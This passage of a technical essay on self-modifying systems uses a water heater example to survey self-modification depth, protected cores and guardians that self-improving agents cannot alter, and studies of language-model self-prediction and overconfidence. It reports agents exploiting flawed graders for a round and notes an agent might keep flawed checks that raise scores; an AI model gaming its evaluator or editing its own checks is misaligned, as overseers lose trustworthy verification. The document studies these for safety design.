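Diemert and Weber define an adaptation as a change that the managing system makes to the managed system, so their types don't directly cover a managing system that rewrites itself. This omission may do little harm in the Type I heater, because the managing system can rewrite how it chooses among the ten presets any number of times, provided it cannot add an eleventh. But the safety argument for the Type III heater depends entirely on the simulation test, so a change to the test could invalidate the argument.

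Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's rules, the mechanisms that revise them and the criteria that judge the revisions. Applied to the heater, this gives four depths of change:

- **Parameters.** The managing system changes the gains.
- **Rules.** It changes how it chooses gains, for example by raising P by 5% after a missed goal instead of 10%.
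- **The mechanism that revises rules.** It changes how it arrives at such rules, for example by learning from the past year's records instead of the past week's.
- **The criterion for judging revisions.** It changes what counts as an improvement, such as the 60-second goal or the pass mark in the simulation.

Koch treats rules and revising mechanisms as a single "structural" grade. A system can change how it learns without representing how it learns, so engineers cannot rule out deep changes just because the system lacks a detailed self-model.

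The engineers also have to define the system's boundary. If the manufacturer's servers retrain the heater's neural network every night and send it back, Koch's term "self-modification" applies only if the system includes the servers. For safety, the retraining belongs on the list either way.

Deeper changes can damage the system's ability to recover. The managing system can correct bad gains after they spoil a few setpoint changes, but a bad revising mechanism may prevent it from noticing or correcting later mistakes. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) similarly argues that human feedback and safety training work only while an AI agent can still learn from them, and that an agent free to change how it learns may lose that ability. The paper warns particularly about agents that can expand their own capacity without limit. In the neural heater, for example,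 a managing system that keeps adding layers while the number of test scenarios stays the same can eventually produce a network that passes every scenario but behaves wildly between them.

Changing the criterion leads to what Koch calls the evaluative lock, because the change itself must be judged by some criterion. Suppose the managing system proposes raising the temperature limit in its simulation from 90 °C to 95 °C, so that more sets of gains can meet the speed goal. The proposal passes if it is judged by the new limit, but a limit of 99 °C would also pass if judged by itself. Under the old limit, the proposal fails because it would admit gains that produce hazardous water.

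The old limit can justify only a stricter one. A limit of 88 °C allows nothing that the 90 °C limit would have ruled out, although it might exclude gains that the heater needs when the flow drops. Loosening the limit requires other support, such as medical evidence about scalds, and a person with the authority to weigh it. Koch argues more generally that every judgement needs a criterion that stays fixed while the judgement is made, even if it changes later. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current AI system that revises its own criterion. Designers normally set it, or a higher criterion constrains it.

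### Hyperagents

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that can edit the mechanism that revises them. Each hyperagent is one program containing a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which rewrites the program, including the meta agent itself. The language model inside the agents never changes. The archive starts with a single simple hyperagent. In each round, a selection rule picks parents from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. Each parent writes a modified copy of itself, an evaluator scores the copy on a set of tasks, and the copy joins the archive if it runs.

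One of the tasks was to predict whether a conference had accepted or rejected a research paper. After 100 rounds, the best agents had a median score of 0.710 on unseen papers. The first agent had scored zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format. When the researchers kept the original meta agent in charge throughout, the median stayed at zero. They also moved the evolved agents, with their meta agents frozen, to a new task: grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Within 50 rounds, the frozen meta agents improved the median score by 0.630, while the original meta agent did not improve it. Transferring only the evolved task agent gave 0.100. The hyperagents had evidently found ways to improve that work on more than one task, such as keeping notes and tracking scores from round to round.

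Letting the agents edit their improvement procedure worked much better than keeping a poor one, but it may be no better than having people write a good one. An older system, whose agents could not edit the procedure, scored 0.590 on the conference papers after the researchers adapted the procedure to the task by hand. The hyperagents' median was higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

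The logs also include a small edit that had a large effect. In one run, a version of the paper reviewer accepted 53% of papers, with 61% accuracy. Two versions later, it accepted 94%, with only 52% accuracy. In its notes, the agent attributed the change to new wording in its instructions, including the phrase "critical yet fair". The evaluator caught the problem, and the next version was an attempt to correct it. That is acceptable in a laboratory, but if the agent had been controlling a physical process, somebody might have been hurt before the next version.

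The agents could not edit the evaluator, the task data, the language model or the number of rounds. Zhang and colleagues fixed these parts for safety, to stop agents from gaming the evaluation and to keep the runs comparable. In the main experiments, they also fixed the rule for selecting parents. In a side experiment that let the agents rewrite this rule, the average test score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the researchers' own rule. None of these differences was statistically significant. Zhang and colleagues regard the remaining fixed parts as a limitation and would like future systems to modify more of them.

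### The dispute over a fixed core

Landauer and Bellman's Wrappings framework has no fixed core or, in their words, "no privileged resource; anything can be replaced". A program in Wrappings poses a problem instead of calling a particular piece of code. A manager then finds the available resources, rules out the unsuitable ones, selects one for the current circumstances, applies it and assesses the result. The managers are resources too, and each of these steps is a problem that another resource could solve.

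A system that can change its own machinery for adapting can deal with faults in that machinery. If the planner is too slow for the conditions, the system can replace it while running. Zhang and colleagues object to stacking a second supervisor on a separate supervising loop to improve it, because the second supervisor could not itself be changed. If nobody can reach the machine, a fault in a part that cannot change may be permanent.

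In practice, Wrappings systems may change less than the slogan suggests, because developers specify which resource suits which problem and the system does not infer it. A cautious team could provide no alternative for the most critical parts, but nothing in the framework prevents those parts from being replaced later. Some part of the system has to enforce the "must not do" guarantees on Landauer's list, and if the system can replace that part, the guarantees are no more reliable than the process that chooses the replacement.

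Safety engineers therefore want a core that the system cannot alter. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends treating a self-improving agent as untrusted code inside a protected environment. It warns that an agent which both proposes and accepts its own updates ends up in a "self-confirming loop". Some recent agents follow this advice. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that edits its own harness but cannot see or change the code that grades it. The system rejects any edit that changes a single byte of a protected file. *Ouroboros* (2026) lets a coding agent rewrite its code and instructions but protects a core of written principles, and the operator can still shut the agent down or restore an earlier version. Written principles protect less than files the agent cannot touch, because they work only if the language model follows them.

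Exo takes a middle position. The agent can rewrite almost everything about how it works, including when and how it improves itself. A protected layer keeps a history that the agent can add to but not erase, stores earlier versions, holds passwords and other credentials, and contains a "guardian" that decides whether a new version may start running. In symbols, if the agent now runs program π and proposes π′, then

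next program = π′ if G(s, π′) = 1, and π otherwise,

where G is the guardian's verdict and s is the current state of the system.

Krentsel and colleagues use this to prove a simple guarantee by induction. Suppose the first program has some property C, and the guardian accepts only programs that have C. Each step either keeps the current program or installs one with C, so every program the system installs has C at the moment of installation. The proof holds no matter how well or badly the agent chooses its edits.

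But it is only as useful as C. Exo's default guardian checks that the new program builds, which doesn't show that the program works correctly or improves on the old one. For the heater, C might be "passes every simulated scenario", which would not protect against limescale if no scenario included it. The proof also assumes that the agent cannot reach the protected layer, which Exo's more permissive developer configuration does not enforce. Restoring an old program also cannot undo what the agent has already done in the outside world.

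The protected layer did not prevent useful adaptation. On a set of simulated office and household tasks, Exo completed new tasks at 61% lower cost than the same agent without self-editing, and both agents passed 96.9% of the tasks. These tests measured cost and success, not safety. The core is also larger than "minimal" might suggest, since the runtime that contains it has about 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1,000 for the agent's initial editable program. Anyone relying on the guarantee has to check the runtime.

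A system also can't correct mistakes in a fixed core. The operator of the Infinity Machine wrote the programs that check its answers, and agents could exploit flaws in two of them for a full round of improvement before they were fixed. A system that could edit its own checks might have repaired them sooner, but it might equally have kept the flaws because they raised its scores.

Much of the disagreement disappears if only people can replace the core. Engineers can then correct a faulty check through the same approval process as any other design change, and the guarantee holds in the meantime. Landauer and Bellman's objection still applies when the fault is in the core and engineers cannot fix it in time. That could happen to a rover, so its designers might reasonably let it replace more of itself than they would allow in a machine on Earth. The heater can shut down and wait for an engineer,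 so its designers can bar it from changing its temperature limit, simulation test, records and power cut-off.

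## Building the system's model of itself

A managing system can judge a change in advance only if it has a model of what it would change. Engineers can write the whole program as a model that the machine interprets, or keep a separate model alongside an ordinary program. They can also let the system learn a model by recording what happens when it acts. Real designs often mix these methods. The water heater's model might combine an equation written by its engineers with a few numbers learned from its temperature records.

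### When the model is the program

Landauer and Bellman developed the Wrappings framework because software researchers cannot use a test system to study alternatives to the basic design decisions built into it. Landauer's *Infrastructure for Studying Infrastructure* (2013) describes how Wrappings avoids this problem by separating each task from the code that performs it.

A knowledge base links each problem that the program can pose, such as "choose gains", to the pieces of code, called resources, that can deal with it. Each entry covers one use of a resource, and includes the circumstances that suit it and how to set it up. Those circumstances are called the context. Developers write the entries, which for the heater might include these:

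| Problem | Context | Resource |
|---|---|---|
| Choose gains | Steady flow for the past minute | Search through ten presets using the heater's model |
| Choose gains | Unsteady flow | Install the most cautious preset |
| Choose gains | No signal from the flow meter | Install the most cautious preset and alert the operator |

A simple loop called the Coordination Manager keeps the program running. It establishes the context once, then repeatedly takes a problem, has it studied, and uses the result to update the context. A small planner called the Study Manager does the studying, in seven steps. If the flow through the heater has just become unsteady, they might go like this:

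1. **Match.** Collect every entry that might apply, here all three.
2. **Resolve.** Eliminate the entries whose conditions fail. The flow is unsteady and the meter is working, so only the second entry survives.
3. **Select.** Choose among the surviving entries.
4. **Adapt.** Fill in the details, such as the current setpoint.
5. **Advise.** Tell whoever posed the problem, which may be a person or another part of the program, what is about to happen.
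6. **Apply.** Run the resource.
7. **Assess.** Judge whether it worked, and pose new problems if necessary.

The advise step is a convenient place to write the audit trail, because it comes after the choice and before the action.

The framework is reflective because each of these steps is itself a posed problem. At the select step, for example, the Study Manager searches the knowledge base for something that can do the selecting. Developers can therefore change how the system makes choices the same way they change how it heats water. They might add an entry that makes the heater compare all the options by simulation whenever the setpoint is above 80 °C. Landauer has also replaced the whole Study Manager, for example with one that tries every applicable resource and returns the best result.

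Selecting a resource could go on forever, since the system would need to select a resource for selecting resources, and so on. Default resources for every step prevent this, and some versions of the Coordination Manager call them directly. The default for the select step must not choose itself when there is an alternative, or no replacement for it would ever run.

### The cost of interpretation

All this takes time. A single problem needs seven steps, or 49 if the system also studies each step as a problem. Landauer acknowledges a conflict between adaptation, which requires many alternatives, and small devices that must respond in real time, which need fast processes that use little power.

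One remedy is to store each answer and reuse it when the same problem comes up in the same context. Landauer expects this to help less in embedded devices, where the context changes quickly. For these he recommends partial evaluation, which means making every decision that has only one possible outcome in advance. This limits the overhead of flexibility to decisions where the system has a real choice. For example, if the heater has only one resource for cutting the power, the program can check that resource's conditions and run it directly, without the Study Manager.

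Partial evaluation can also help with assurance, because engineers can test the shortcut it produces like ordinary code. But the shortcut is valid only while the relevant entries stay the same. If somebody adds a better way to cut the power, the heater won't use it until the engineers rebuild the shortcut.

The Wrappings framework works best for new systems. Landauer and Bellman start with scenarios that describe what future users expect, turn these into rough models, and refine them until they specify how everything should happen. To add the framework to existing software without altering its source code, engineers would have to write a compiler that diverts the program's function calls. The compiler may be worth writing for a spacecraft that has to reorganise itself far from any engineer, but a manufacturer with a well-tested heater controller has little reason to write one.

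### A separate model kept in step

The usual alternative is to leave the program alone and give the managing system a model of it, an approach called "models at run time". *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Cheng, Eder and colleagues, 2015) calls Maes's causal connection descriptive when the system updates the model and prescriptive when the model alters the system. The heater needs both directions. Its model has to follow the flow and temperature, and when the managing system edits the gains in the model, the executor has to install them in the controller.

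Such a model can make checking easier while the system runs. Before deployment, engineers have to consider every condition in the operational domain. If they divide the heater's domain into steps of 1 °C and 1 litre a minute, there are 240 combinations of inflow temperature and flow. Once the heater is running, it can measure both. If neither can change by more than one step before the next check, the managing system has to examine only nine combinations. That assumption fails when someone suddenly half closes a valve.

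Cheng and colleagues propose adding checks to every part of the MAPE-K loop. For instance, the planner would test a plan against the requirements, and the executor would confirm after the change that the system was still in a safe state. They point out that these checks can be only as good as the models they rely on.

Landauer and Bellman list four tasks involved in using a separate model, and the causal connection can break at any of them:

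- **Monitoring** means collecting the right information. If a technician replaces a 20-kilowatt heating element with an 18-kilowatt one and no sensor detects the difference, the model will keep the old figure.
- **Interpretation** means turning raw data into something the model can use. The heater records thousands of temperatures, none of them labelled "overshoot". A program that mistakes one noisy reading for an overshoot will put a false event into the model.
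- **Resolution** means deciding what to change when the model and the data disagree. The model may be wrong, but so may the sensor.
- **Adaptation** means carrying out the change. If the power fails at the wrong moment, the model may show new gains while the controller still has the old ones.

Even correct updates are little use if they arrive too late for the system to act on them.

Landauer and Bellman say these difficulties arise because a separate model does not generate the system's behaviour. They compare architectural models to scaffolding, which builders put aside once the structure stands. But separation also has a safety advantage. If the heater's model turns out to be wrong, the managing system can stop using it and the controller can keep running with its last tested gains. A program that runs by interpreting its model has no such controller to fall back on unless its designers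 provide one.

#### A poor model of a computer chip

Donyanavard, Rahmani and colleagues (2020), in *Intelligent Management of Mobile Systems through Computational Self-Awareness*, measured what happens when a controller relies on an inaccurate model. They studied a four-core processor whose controller adjusts the clock frequency to keep power consumption at a target. The chip's dynamic power is

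power = C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance, V the voltage and f the frequency. The chip needs a higher voltage at high frequencies, so power does not rise in a straight line. Between 800 and 1,600 MHz, the frequency doubles and the voltage rises from 0.90 to 1.25 volts, which makes the dynamic power almost four times as high.

The researchers fitted one straight-line model to the full range from 200 to 2,000 MHz, and another to the range from 200 to 1,200 MHz, where a straight line fits better. They then built a controller from each. Both controllers kept power within 1% of the target, but the mean squared error was 0.013 with the full-range model and 0.003 with the narrower one. After a change of target, the full-range controller took an average of 100 milliseconds to settle and the other took 40. The controllers act every 50 milliseconds, so the narrower-range controller often needed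 only one adjustment to reach the new target. Donyanavard and colleagues warn that an inaccurate model could waste power, or even keep an overheating chip at an unsafe frequency.

The designers stored a set of gains for each frequency range and had the controller switch between them, a technique called gain scheduling. They did not let the controller correct itself while running because that is resource-intensive and invalidates guarantees established at design time. Each set of gains works poorly outside its own range, so when the power target changes, the controller temporarily uses gains designed for the full range. This design is similar to the heater with ten presets. It suits systems where engineers understand the physics well enough to know where one model stops working and which should replace it.

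### Learning the model from behaviour

Engineers cannot write a machine's model of itself in advance if its body may change in ways they did not foresee. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that inferred its own structure by comparing its motor commands with its sensor readings as it moved. The robot kept several candidate models of its body and chose movements for which they made different predictions, so that each result would rule some out. It then used the best model to plan how to walk. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot revised its model and found another way to walk.

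Lipson's group has since replaced the explicit description of the body with a neural network. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022; journal version 2025), by Yuhang Hu, Boyuan Chen and Lipson, describes a network that predicts a robot's future states from its motor commands and a sequence of images from its own camera, which is its only view of the world. The training data needs no labels because the robot can compare each prediction with what happened next. Realistic simulators can provide much of the early training before the robot practises in the real world.

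The network learns the effects of the robot's weight distribution, shape, friction, motors and sensor delays without representing any of them separately. This makes it useful when engineers don't know those quantities, but harder to inspect than an explicit model of the body, in which an engineer can look up the length of a leg. To check the network, the engineer has to test its predictions.

The network needs a sequence of images because a single one shows where the robot is but not how it is moving. The same idea can help systems with very few sensors. In a longer version of *System Development at Run Time*, Landauer and Bellman describe a mathematical result about joining m consecutive readings into a single point. If the long-run behaviour of a chaotic system has fractal dimension d, which roughly measures its complexity, the sequence of points almost always has the same dynamics as the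 original system when

m > 2d + 1.

If d is 2, six readings are enough. In principle, a system could therefore learn about hidden quantities from the history of one sensor. But the result assumes the underlying dynamics stay the same. If the heater changes its gains halfway through the recording, the readings come from two different systems, so the learning program has to account for when each change took place.

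A learned model also depends on what the system has tried. Bellman argues that complex systems need "play time", in which they explore their abilities, test their limits somewhere safe, practise for emergencies and get corrections from human coaches. The heater could try large gains while its outflow ran into a drain. Without such trials, it would have no data about the conditions that matter most for safety.

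However, practice cannot make up for a concept missing from the model. In Bellman's example, a breeze affects the toy cars at soccer practice. A car whose model doesn't include wind might attribute the effect to its own steering and wrongly adjust its turning ratio, then steer badly once the air is still. She says a system could in theory work out that it needs a new parameter. The heater's physics is simple, so engineers would do better to write the equations themselves and let the system learn only quantities that drift, such as the effect of limescale.

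### Trying options before acting

A self-model is most useful when the system can use it to predict what a change would do before making it. Landauer calls this speculative simulation. The system sets up scenarios, evaluates them, and uses the results to choose its actions or even change its goals. Before installing new gains, the heater could simulate each preset at several flows, discard any that produced hazardous water, and choose among the rest.

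Robots often use a self-model for model predictive control. The controller simulates several sequences of motor commands, carries out only the beginning of the best one, then takes new measurements and simulates again. These repeated measurements limit how far the robot can follow a mistaken forecast. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* describes a self-model that any model predictive controller can use.

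A good simulation needs more than a self-model. Donyanavard and colleagues add models of other controllers that may act before the system's next decision. If a separate device controls the heater's pump, for example, the simulation has to predict when the flow will change. Landauer also wants models of things unrelated to the task. A self-driving car needs a model of squirrels and what they might do, and he thinks relying on a general model of "anomalies" instead would be much harder.

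Wrappings makes it easy to simulate a plan with the same program that will carry it out. Landauer keeps the posed problems and changes the context, so that the problems lead to simulated resources instead of real ones. Engineers then don't have to maintain a second version of the plan, but they need to make sure that a mistake in the context can't send a command meant for the simulation to the real heating element.

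Simulation also has to be fast. Heylighen (1993), in *The Principle of Incomplete Knowledge*, points out that a model has to be simpler than the thing it represents, because otherwise trying an option in the model would take as long as trying it in reality. Suppose the heater can simulate two minutes of operation in 0.12 seconds, and a drop in flow becomes dangerous in 8 seconds. Testing ten presets at five flows would take 6 seconds, leaving 2 seconds to react. Testing them at ten flows would take 12 seconds, which is too long. The heater could install its most cautious preset first and then run the longer simulation.

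When the system chooses the option with the best forecast, it tends to choose one whose forecast is too optimistic. If ten sets of gains would all really produce a peak of 84 °C, and their forecasts are wrong by up to 3 °C in either direction, the set that looks safest will probably be one whose forecast is too low. Comparing more options makes this worse, because at least one of them is more likely to have a forecast that is far too low. The heater therefore needs a safety margin that allows for this selection effect as well as for the usual forecast error.

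### Finding the faulty part of a model

When forecasts start to go wrong, the system has to identify what is causing the poor behaviour and decide whether to adjust an existing model or build a new one. Landauer calls this model deficiency analysis, and counts a model as deficient if it gives wrong answers, is too slow, uses too many resources or interferes with other models.

The heater could start by testing its model at two power settings. At a flow of 12 litres a minute, the model forecasts that 10 kilowatts will warm the water by 12 °C and 20 kilowatts by 24 °C. If the outflow is 2 °C cooler than forecast at both settings, the heater's reading of the inflow temperature is probably 2 °C too high. If the outflow is 1.2 °C cooler at the lower setting and 2.4 °C cooler at the higher one, the error grows with the power, so the element may be supplying 10% less heat than the model assumes.

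A faulty flow meter could produce the same pattern, because the rise in temperature depends on the power divided by the flow. The heater can tell the two faults apart by timing how long the tank takes to settle after a change in power, which depends on the flow but not on the size of the change. If it skipped this step and attributed the pattern to the element, its forecasts would improve at the current flow, but its figures for both the flow and the power would be wrong.

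The heater should run such experiments only at temperatures well below the limit. It also has to keep its gains fixed during them, because otherwise either the fault or the new gains could have caused the change in temperature.

Models also need pruning, because as the system learns, it may store many nearly identical cases, each with its own exceptions. Landauer calls simplifying this knowledge by merging or removing terms and relationships "constructive forgetting". The heater might combine "January morning" and "February morning" into "cold inflow" if the same gains work for both.

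A program that removes uncommon cases to save space can delete the ones that matter most. If the heater has recorded 10,000 setpoint changes and the flow collapsed during three of them, the program will delete those three. Engineers can mark dangerous cases as permanent and keep the original records where the managing system cannot erase them, so that they can rebuild the model if it loses something important.

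### The "Get Stuck" argument

Landauer believes that every system that keeps learning in a complex environment will eventually have to change the terms it uses to describe the world. He bases this on the "Get Stuck" theorems from computational semiotics, the study of how computing systems use symbols. The central idea, according to his workshop slides, is that there are only so many structures of a given size, so a system in a sufficiently complex environment will eventually need expressions that are too large to use effectively or in time.

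The slides do not set out a proof, but simple counting shows how the argument could work. With a vocabulary of k terms, the number of different expressions containing up to n terms is

k + k² + … + kⁿ.

Ten terms give 1,110 expressions of up to three terms, so the 1,111th thing the system needs to describe will require at least four. Each extra term allows about ten times as many descriptions, so descriptions lengthen slowly, and names alone would take a very long time to become unmanageable.

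Rules for what to do grow much faster. If there are s situations and g possible responses, there are gˢ ways to assign a response to every situation. A description of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ of them. A notation that can express every possible rule therefore needs

b ≥ s × log₂ g

for at least some of the rules. Suppose the heater chooses among eight presets by looking at 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the inflow is below 5 °C. There are about a million situations, and an arbitrary rule needs about 400 kilobytes. With 40 conditions, it needs about 400 gigabytes. A cleverer notation will not help much in general. Fewer than one rule in 500 can have a description even ten bits shorter than this, because there are not enough short descriptions to go round.

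The argument shows that a system will eventually run out of space if it keeps adding arbitrary distinctions, and that new terms bring only temporary relief. A system can give a short name to a combination it uses often, but the supply of short names is limited, so other things must have longer ones. Landauer accepts that changing the symbols only postpones the problem, but adds that this might be good enough for a particular application.

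But the counting does not show that any real system will get stuck, because it applies to arbitrary rules and the physical world is full of regularities. One short equation relates the heater's temperature to its power at every flow, so its model does not need a separate entry for each flow. A fixed operational domain also limits how many distinctions matter. A large model does not have to be slow either, because the system can use an index to find the right entry without reading all the others. For a machine with a narrow job, engineers can set a maximum size for the model and test whether the system still responds in time at that size.

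The argument is more worrying for a machine that must operate for years in an environment nobody has described. In *Intelligent System Architectures with Wrappings*, Landauer and Bellman (2002) described a system they were developing that would recognise when its symbols were inadequate, define new ones and rewrite itself in the new terms. They called this "hard to implement". More than twenty years later, Landauer considered integration infrastructure such as Wrappings "largely solved" and thought there were plausible ways to create models, but saw only the possible beginnings of a way to manage representations.

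Changing the terms would also make a system harder to assure. If the heater replaced "flow" with a concept of its own, engineers could no longer compare its new records with the old ones, and a limit written in litres a minute might no longer refer to anything. Landauer treats how much of this work to leave to the running system as a design decision. For the heater, the engineers can do all of it themselves.

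## Testing whether the self-model predicts the system

The heater's managing system uses its self-model to discard dangerous gains before installing them. If the model forecasts a peak of 84 °C but the water reaches 92 °C, the check can let dangerous gains through. Engineers need to know how often the forecasts are right, under which conditions, and whether they are still right after the latest change.

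### Scoring the forecasts

The test compares forecasts with what the system then does:

1. **Record the configuration.** Note the versions of the self-model and the controller, so that each score belongs to a known system.
2. **Log each forecast before acting**, in an audit trail that the managing system cannot edit. An entry might read: "Preset 4, inflow 8 °C, flow 6 litres a minute, setpoint 80 °C: peak between 81 °C and 85 °C, with 95% confidence."
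3. **Use conditions from which the model has not learned.** Spread them over the operational domain, with extra tests at slow flows and high setpoints. Where it is safe, include presets that the managing system would have rejected, because otherwise nobody finds out whether it was right to reject them.
4. **Score the forecasts.** Count how often the result falls outside the interval, and note how wide the intervals are and on which side the misses fall.
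5. **Give an outside model the same data** and score its forecasts on the same tests.
6. **Repeat after every change** to the controller, the self-model or the hardware.

The width of the forecast interval matters because an interval from 10 °C to 100 °C would almost never miss but would be useless. It also matters whether the water is hotter or cooler than forecast, since 2 °C hotter may scald someone, while 2 °C cooler is a nuisance. The same steps work for a robot that has learned a model of its own body.

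In Landauer and Bellman's strict kind of self-modelling system, the last step applies even to corrections of the model, because correcting the model also changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

Suppose the heater makes 200 forecasts with 95% intervals. If the intervals are right, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 results should fall outside them. If the misses are independent, their standard deviation is

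√(200 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 3.1.

Twenty-two misses would be almost four standard deviations above the expected number. An accurate model would do that badly in only about one test in 2,000, so the engineers should conclude that the self-model is out of date. Limescale may have built up since the heater last updated the model. Until someone finds the cause, the managing system should stop using the model to choose gains and go back to its most cautious preset.

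Engineers should choose the alarm level before the test. With an accurate model, an alarm set at 17 misses would go off by chance after about one update in 42, and an alarm set at 20 after about one in 375. But the higher level lets more real faults through. If the true miss rate had doubled to 10%, the heater would reach 20 misses only slightly more than half the time.

These figures are valid only if the misses are independent. Two hundred forecasts from one cold week share the same inflow and heating element, so one unusual condition could cause most of the misses, or a fault could go unnoticed in a quiet week.

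### Comparing the self-model with an outside model

If an outside model predicts the heater's behaviour equally well from the same records, the self-model provides no information beyond those records. Engineers may then prefer the outside model, because the managing system cannot alter it. If the self-model predicts better, it may be using information missing from the records, such as the accumulated error inside the PID controller.

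Research on language models calls this advantage privileged access. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, defines it as access to internal variables that nobody can reliably recover from behaviour alone. The comparison can expose false signs of such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts an experiment in which a language model correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, but a different model could work out the temperature just as well from the same prompt and text.

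*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether a language model predicts its own behaviour better than another model trained on that behaviour does. The researchers trained Llama 70B on examples of its own behaviour to predict details such as the second character of its answer to a given prompt. They then trained GPT-4o, a more capable model, on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so a difference in general ability could not explain the advantage.

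They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, without including any further questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A self-modifying system needs predictions that update with its behaviour in this way, but these were too inaccurate for engineers to use.

The advantage was also narrow. The models did no better than a simple guess at predicting features of long outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when challenged (76.5% against 74.5%). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) adds that one model may predict itself better than it predicts another simply because the two differ in their training data or built-in tendencies.

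### Predicting general tendencies

Safety engineers care more about how often a system misbehaves, and in which situations, than about details such as the second character of an answer. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models from six laboratories could predict this about themselves, using nine sets of behavioural tests. One set measured, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user disagreed. Blandfort and Pawar then measured the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions carry no information about which situations are worse.

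| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown its own past results | 0.19 |
| A separate model, shown the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, shown the same questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

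The models could roughly predict how AI systems behave in general, but could hardly predict how they themselves differed from other systems. Larger and newer models did not do detectably better. Yet the models did differ, and in some of the tests most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to each model.

The self-reports were also biased. In the tests where a high rate was harmful, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar therefore warn against being reassured by a statement such as "I would not".

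Training four models on records of their own behaviour made them better at predicting that behaviour on narrow questions, but it also changed the behaviour. The tracked measure shifted by about 27 percentage points in one model and only 4 in another. An engineer who scored the first model against its old records would be testing its memory of how it behaved before the training.

Other evidence is more favourable to self-knowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers helped observers predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. Blandfort and Pawar suggest a distinction that could reconcile the two results. The computation for a single prompt represents what the model will do with that prompt, but no one computation represents how often it misbehaves across hundreds of situations. If so, a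 language model's self-reports might contain some information about the answer it is giving but very little about how it tends to behave.

Questions about a specific change may be easier to answer. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would change their behaviour, then checked the predictions by making the edit. In one case, a model misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's two parameters. Training on such cases improved the models' predictions on prompts from a different source and on a separate kind of test. Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. Likewise, if engineers can safely try new gains on the heater, a trial is more useful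 than a forecast.

### Reports about internal states

A self-report could also help by revealing a change inside the system. To test such reports, researchers need an internal state they know, and the easiest way to know it is to set it themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments that do this, first published in 2025 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Lindsey recorded a model's activations, the numbers inside its network, as it responded to a request to talk about a word such as "dust". He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that represented dust. He then added this pattern to the activations during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

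A trial counted as a success only if the model reported noticing an injection before it mentioned the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best setting, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. In one failed trial, where the injected pattern was for "ocean", it denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining that he might inject a thought, its answers suggested awareness in 2 of 50 trials.

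An alarm with these properties would be informative when it went off, but its silence would be very little evidence that the system was intact. If half the trials involve tampering, and the alarm detects 20% of those cases with no false alarms, there is still a 44% chance of tampering when it stays silent.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, questioned what models detect when they report tampering. They added trials in which the prompt pushed a model towards a concept without anyone altering its activations. Four openly available models often reported tampering in these trials too, even when explicitly instructed to distinguish the prompt's influence from tampering. Their reports therefore seemed to track whether something was odd rather than whether someone had altered their internal state. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models that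 Lindsey used.

They also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels computed from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well, so success did not require access to the activations. A general anomaly alarm may still be useful to an operator, but it does not identify which part of the system to repair.

### Forecasting success at a task

A managing system often needs to answer the simpler question of whether an action will work before taking it. Language models are far too confident in their answers. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 100 difficult software repairs. Another agent built on the same model then inspected each repair and estimated the probability that it worked. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and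 colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model on mathematics. The model chose open conjectures that it thought it had at least an even chance of resolving, and recorded a probability for each before trying. An audit removed unsuitable problems, leaving 87.

| Study | Model | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
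| Kaddour and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Khaitan and colleagues | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

The model resolved nine open conjectures, but its own forecasts implied that it would resolve about 54. If those probabilities had been right and the problems independent, the chance of nine or fewer successes would have been about 10⁻²⁴.

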